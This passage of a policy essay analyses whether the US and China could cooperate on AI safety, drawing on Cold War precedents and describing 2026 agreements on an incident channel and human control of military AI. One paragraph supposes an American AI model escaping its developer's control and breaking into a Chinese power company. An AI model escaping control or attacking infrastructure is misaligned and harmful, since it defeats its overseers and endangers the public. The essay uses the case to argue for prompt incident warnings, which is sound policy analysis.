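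A Republican president would have a further problem because most MAGA supporters, who are Trump's most loyal voters, still want to limit China's power even though he has moved towards cooperation. Another Republican with less influence over them would be more vulnerable to a challenger who called an AI agreement a giveaway. A Democrat would have more support within the party but could expect Republican leaders to attack the deal as soon as it became public.

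A leader can also avoid a backlash over a policy most people oppose if they don't feel strongly about it, as Trump seems to have done with the H200 sales before the Nvidia scandal.

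## Framing, sequencing and safeguards that help cooperation survive

Four cases of US cooperation with Moscow went ahead despite the Cold War or criticism in Congress. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons in 1962, docked a spacecraft with a Soviet one in 1975, began paying to dismantle Soviet weapons in 1991 and brought Russia into its space station in 1993. Because all four went ahead, they are better evidence of what helps cooperation survive than of how often it does.

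### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone without the right code from arming it. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally's troops might otherwise have used a weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so officials wanted Moscow to have locks too. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan, without explaining how to build the locks.

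The speech caused little controversy, since it gave the Soviets a concept but no hardware. It is unclear how much they gained, because they were developing their own controls.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the complexity of a safety technology affects how easily rivals can share it. A simple idea can be explained in a speech. A sophisticated lock on a nuclear weapon is part of the weapon's design, and engineers have to work together closely to teach others to build one. That takes trust, and it may reveal how the weapon works or how to defeat the lock. American and Russian laboratories built such trust in the 1990s, but Washington did not share its locks with China.

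Help with AI safety also varies in how much it reveals. One government could easily advise another to require two people's approval before anyone copies a model's weights, but helping it build a monitoring system into its best model would mean learning how that model works.

### Apollo–Soyuz

President Nixon and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin agreed in May 1972 to a joint space flight, and an Apollo and a Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975. Critics complained that the United States was spending about $250 million to teach the Soviets how to run a complex space project. William Proxmire, the Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee on NASA's budget, thought Soviet spacecraft were unsafe and wanted the mission delayed after a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975.

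NASA's best answer to the charge that it was giving away technology was how it had divided the work. Engineers from both countries agreed on the dimensions and behaviour of a docking mechanism, and then each country built its own. The Soviets also had to explain to NASA why three cosmonauts had died in 1971 and let American astronauts visit their launch site at Baikonur. Television viewers could see that each country had supplied a spacecraft and a crew.

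The flight did not visibly hurt President Ford politically, but it did not lead to lasting cooperation. Plans to dock the space shuttle with a Soviet station were never carried out, and President Reagan let the 1972 space agreement lapse in 1982 after the Polish government imposed martial law.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In the autumn of 1991 Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the collapsing Soviet Union. Americans were worried about a recession, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan after colleagues attacked it as foreign aid.

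Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. On 21 November they invited senators to a breakfast where Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, explained how the Soviet government could lose control of its warheads. Four days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to provide up to $400 million for securing and destroying weapons. The danger was much the same as a few weeks earlier, but the new plan was smaller, had sponsors from both parties and dealt only with weapons. The money came from existing Pentagon funds, and the law favoured American contractors.

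Critics of the Nunn-Lugar programme objected that paying to destroy old Russian missiles freed Moscow's money for new ones. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, lawmakers provided $300 million of the $371 million President Clinton requested for fiscal year 1996, and later barred spending on extras such as housing for Russian officers. The programme survived these cuts and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. Russia received money and equipment, such as secure railway wagons, but no weapon designs. In 2013 a richer Russian government let the main agreement expire.

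### Russia joins the space station

On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the American space station. That September the United States and Russia agreed to combine their station plans. The following June, the House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to cancel the project.

Russian participation gave members of Congress a foreign policy reason to support an expensive science project. The project would employ Russian rocket engineers who might otherwise have worked for countries such as Iran, and Russia had also agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. But Russian participation can't explain all 62 extra votes. NASA had also redesigned the station to cut costs, and the White House and contractors lobbied hard to protect it and the jobs it supported in many districts.

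Members of Congress became angry later in the decade, when Russia ran short of money and delivered a crucial module for the International Space Station more than two years late. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia's space agency over Russian help to Iran's missile programme, then relaxed the restriction in 2005 because NASA needed seats on Soyuz. The partnership continued even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's part of the station provided most of the propulsion and the American part most of the power, so neither country could easily leave.

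### Which conditions hold for China and AI

The four cases had different kinds of protection from domestic attack:

| | Nuclear locks | Apollo–Soyuz | Weapons dismantlement | Space station | US and China on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Yes | Little | Yes | Some | Yes, but its size is disputed |
| Visible reciprocity | No | Yes | Some | Yes | Hard to show |
| Limited disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For warnings, but not for joint development |
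| Jobs at home | No | Some | Some | Many | Few |
| Early briefing of legislators | Little | Some | Yes | Yes | Little so far |
| A weak rival | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The case in the last row is the most discouraging for pooling AI development. While Moscow was strong, it received an idea and a docking design. More extensive cooperation began when Russia could barely pay its engineers and Americans feared its weakness more than its strength. China, by contrast, can fund its own AI research, and Americans fear that it will overtake them.

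The rivalry persists despite the shared danger. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of the ratification premium, says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

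Jobs do not do much to protect cooperation from backlash either. Chip sales earn money for American firms, but they are the part of AI trade that most Americans want to ban. A joint laboratory would employ few people and might compete with American companies. Briefing legislators early is the easiest condition to meet, because it depends only on the president.

### What rivals could safely study together

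Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk depends on the subject of the research. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper judged two areas potentially suitable:

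- verification, meaning ways to check what another country is doing with AI, such as whether a data centre is training a very large model
- shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for reporting an accident or testing a model before release

Both sides have to understand a verification method before either will trust it, so there is less reason to keep it secret. Protocols mostly describe what people should do and reveal little about how a model works.

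Joint testing for dangerous abilities is riskier. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about such weapons, and a developer could use the questions to train a more dangerous model. Governments could reduce this risk by exchanging advice on how to design and run tests while keeping the questions to themselves.

Cooperation in a low-risk area can still cause a scandal. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories were working on verification when the Cox affair disrupted their exchanges. Verification research would be easier for a president to defend than a chip sale, but its technical merits would not protect it if a participant turned out to be a spy.

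### A staged plan

Two governments could start with warnings about accidents and share more only after the earlier arrangements had worked:

| Stage | What each side would learn | What a US president would need |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | That something has gone wrong and who may be at risk | No vote in Congress |
| Common definitions and testing methods | How the other side judges a model | Usually no vote, but licences for any controlled know-how |
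| Checks on each other's tests | Roughly what the other side's models can do | Access to private companies, perhaps through a new law |
| Joint safety research on small or open models | How the other side's researchers work | Licences for controlled techniques |
| Joint development of advanced models | Most of what the partners know | Many licences, the companies' consent and probably public money |

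The order keeps the disclosures that are hardest to reverse until last. It also gives a president some evidence to show Congress. If Beijing had sent prompt warnings for three years, a senator could no longer say that it never keeps such promises, though keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that it would keep a harder one.

Later stages would need stronger safeguards. Inspections could show whether a partner was following the rules, but they might also reveal its secrets. In the 1990s, American and Russian scientists working on a similar problem developed equipment that could measure a warhead component behind a screen and display only whether it passed. An AI version might run an agreed test on a secret model and report only the score. Both sides would have to trust the software, and the owner would have to prove it had supplied the right model.

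A sealed facility would keep the shared model in one building with no outside network connection. The partners could split the key to the encrypted weights so that neither could use them alone, and both could check any file before it left. This would make the weights harder to steal, but researchers would still go home with what they had learned. The Bucy task force worried most about this kind of transfer in 1976.

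An exit clause lets a partner suspend the project if, for example, it finds that the other has moved chips to a military laboratory. The clause would reassure legislators but might make Beijing less willing to depend on the project. The space station survived partly because leaving was so difficult. A sensible compromise would make it easy to pause new sharing but harder to end incident warnings, which both countries would need most in a crisis.

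### The Trump–Xi agreements of 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping have taken the first of these steps and may be starting on the next. In July Reuters reported plans for talks on AI led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to try to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "frontier model". Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. The United States made the first move, which in Brutger's experiments helped leaders who compromised.

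After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). It said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing's statement called it AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That difference is harmless, but disagreement about what "incident" means might do harm. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but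 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If an American AI model escaped its developer's control and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But American officials would have to admit fault and reveal what the model can do, so they would be tempted to wait until they knew more. If the two countries hadn't agreed on a threshold or deadline for warnings, officials could wait for days without breaking any promise.

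Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges are close to the protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues considered suitable for rivals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second, if a human had launched the overall operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans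 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

Trump gave away very little, since the agreements include no chips, model weights or joint research, and his administration tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety,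 while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### How Congress and commentators reacted

Members of both parties criticized Xi's September visit, but mostly for reasons other than the AI talks. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for such a lavish welcome. He still hoped for some progress on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026). Other Republican senators pressed for arms sales to Taiwan. Chuck Schumer also attacked Trump, but over export controls, according to Roll Call.

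Some Democrats wanted Trump to go further. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for advanced AI, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A president who only wants to talk may therefore face more criticism for doing too little than for conceding too much.

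Most of these comments came before the White House announced the channel, so they responded to the summit rather than to the channel's terms. The Shenzhen statement was a harder test because it came a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, when Congress was angry about technology reaching China. Lawmakers directed that anger at chips, and there is little sign that they criticized the dialogue. It may have escaped criticism because it shared so little, or because Trump had a reputation for toughness on China.

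Commentators were cautiously positive. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying that regular contact between officials could make relations more stable. That stability would be useful even if the two countries went no further.

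### Whether small steps lead to pooling

A staged plan can easily stop after its first stage. If each of the five stages in the table has a 70% chance of leading to the next, a plan that starts with incident warnings has a 24% chance of reaching joint development. The true chance is probably lower, because the later steps are much harder than the early ones. Apollo–Soyuz succeeded technically, but American and Soviet crews did not fly together again before the Soviet Union collapsed.

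Small steps could make pooling less likely. Trump can point to the incident channel when someone asks what he is doing about AI risk, which reduces the pressure to do more. Officials who learn to manage accidents through warnings may also see less need for a joint laboratory.

Supporters of gradual cooperation can reply that a president who proposed a joint laboratory tomorrow would almost certainly fail, and that a warning could prevent a war even if no further cooperation followed. These points justify having a warning channel, but they give little reason to expect the two governments to pool their technology. Joint development would need something that the early stages do not provide, such as a serious accident that frightened both governments or a technical problem that neither could solve alone.

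### The cost of secrecy

Leaders who hide their cooperation because they fear political attacks at home give their opponents a second complaint if the secret comes out, as happened when senators learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947. Some confidentiality is still useful, since negotiators need to explore ideas they might later drop, and publishing an incident report too soon could help hackers.

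The risk of a leak grows with time and with the number of people who know about the project. If a secret project has a 10% chance of leaking each year, it has a 41% chance of leaking within five years. Suppose a leak would do the president 40 units of harm, because critics could attack both the project and the concealment. The expected harm from five years of secrecy is then about 16 units. If announcing the project openly carries a 50% chance of a backlash but limits the harm to 20 units, the expected harm from openness is 10. Secrecy would still make sense for a one-year project, because its expected harm would be only 4.

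A president can protect sensitive details without hiding the agreement. The White House could publish what each side has promised, what each will not share and how either can withdraw, and keep the technical procedures in a classified annex. It could show the annex to each party's leaders on the intelligence committees before signing. Some of them might leak it or demand changes, but they would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't been told.
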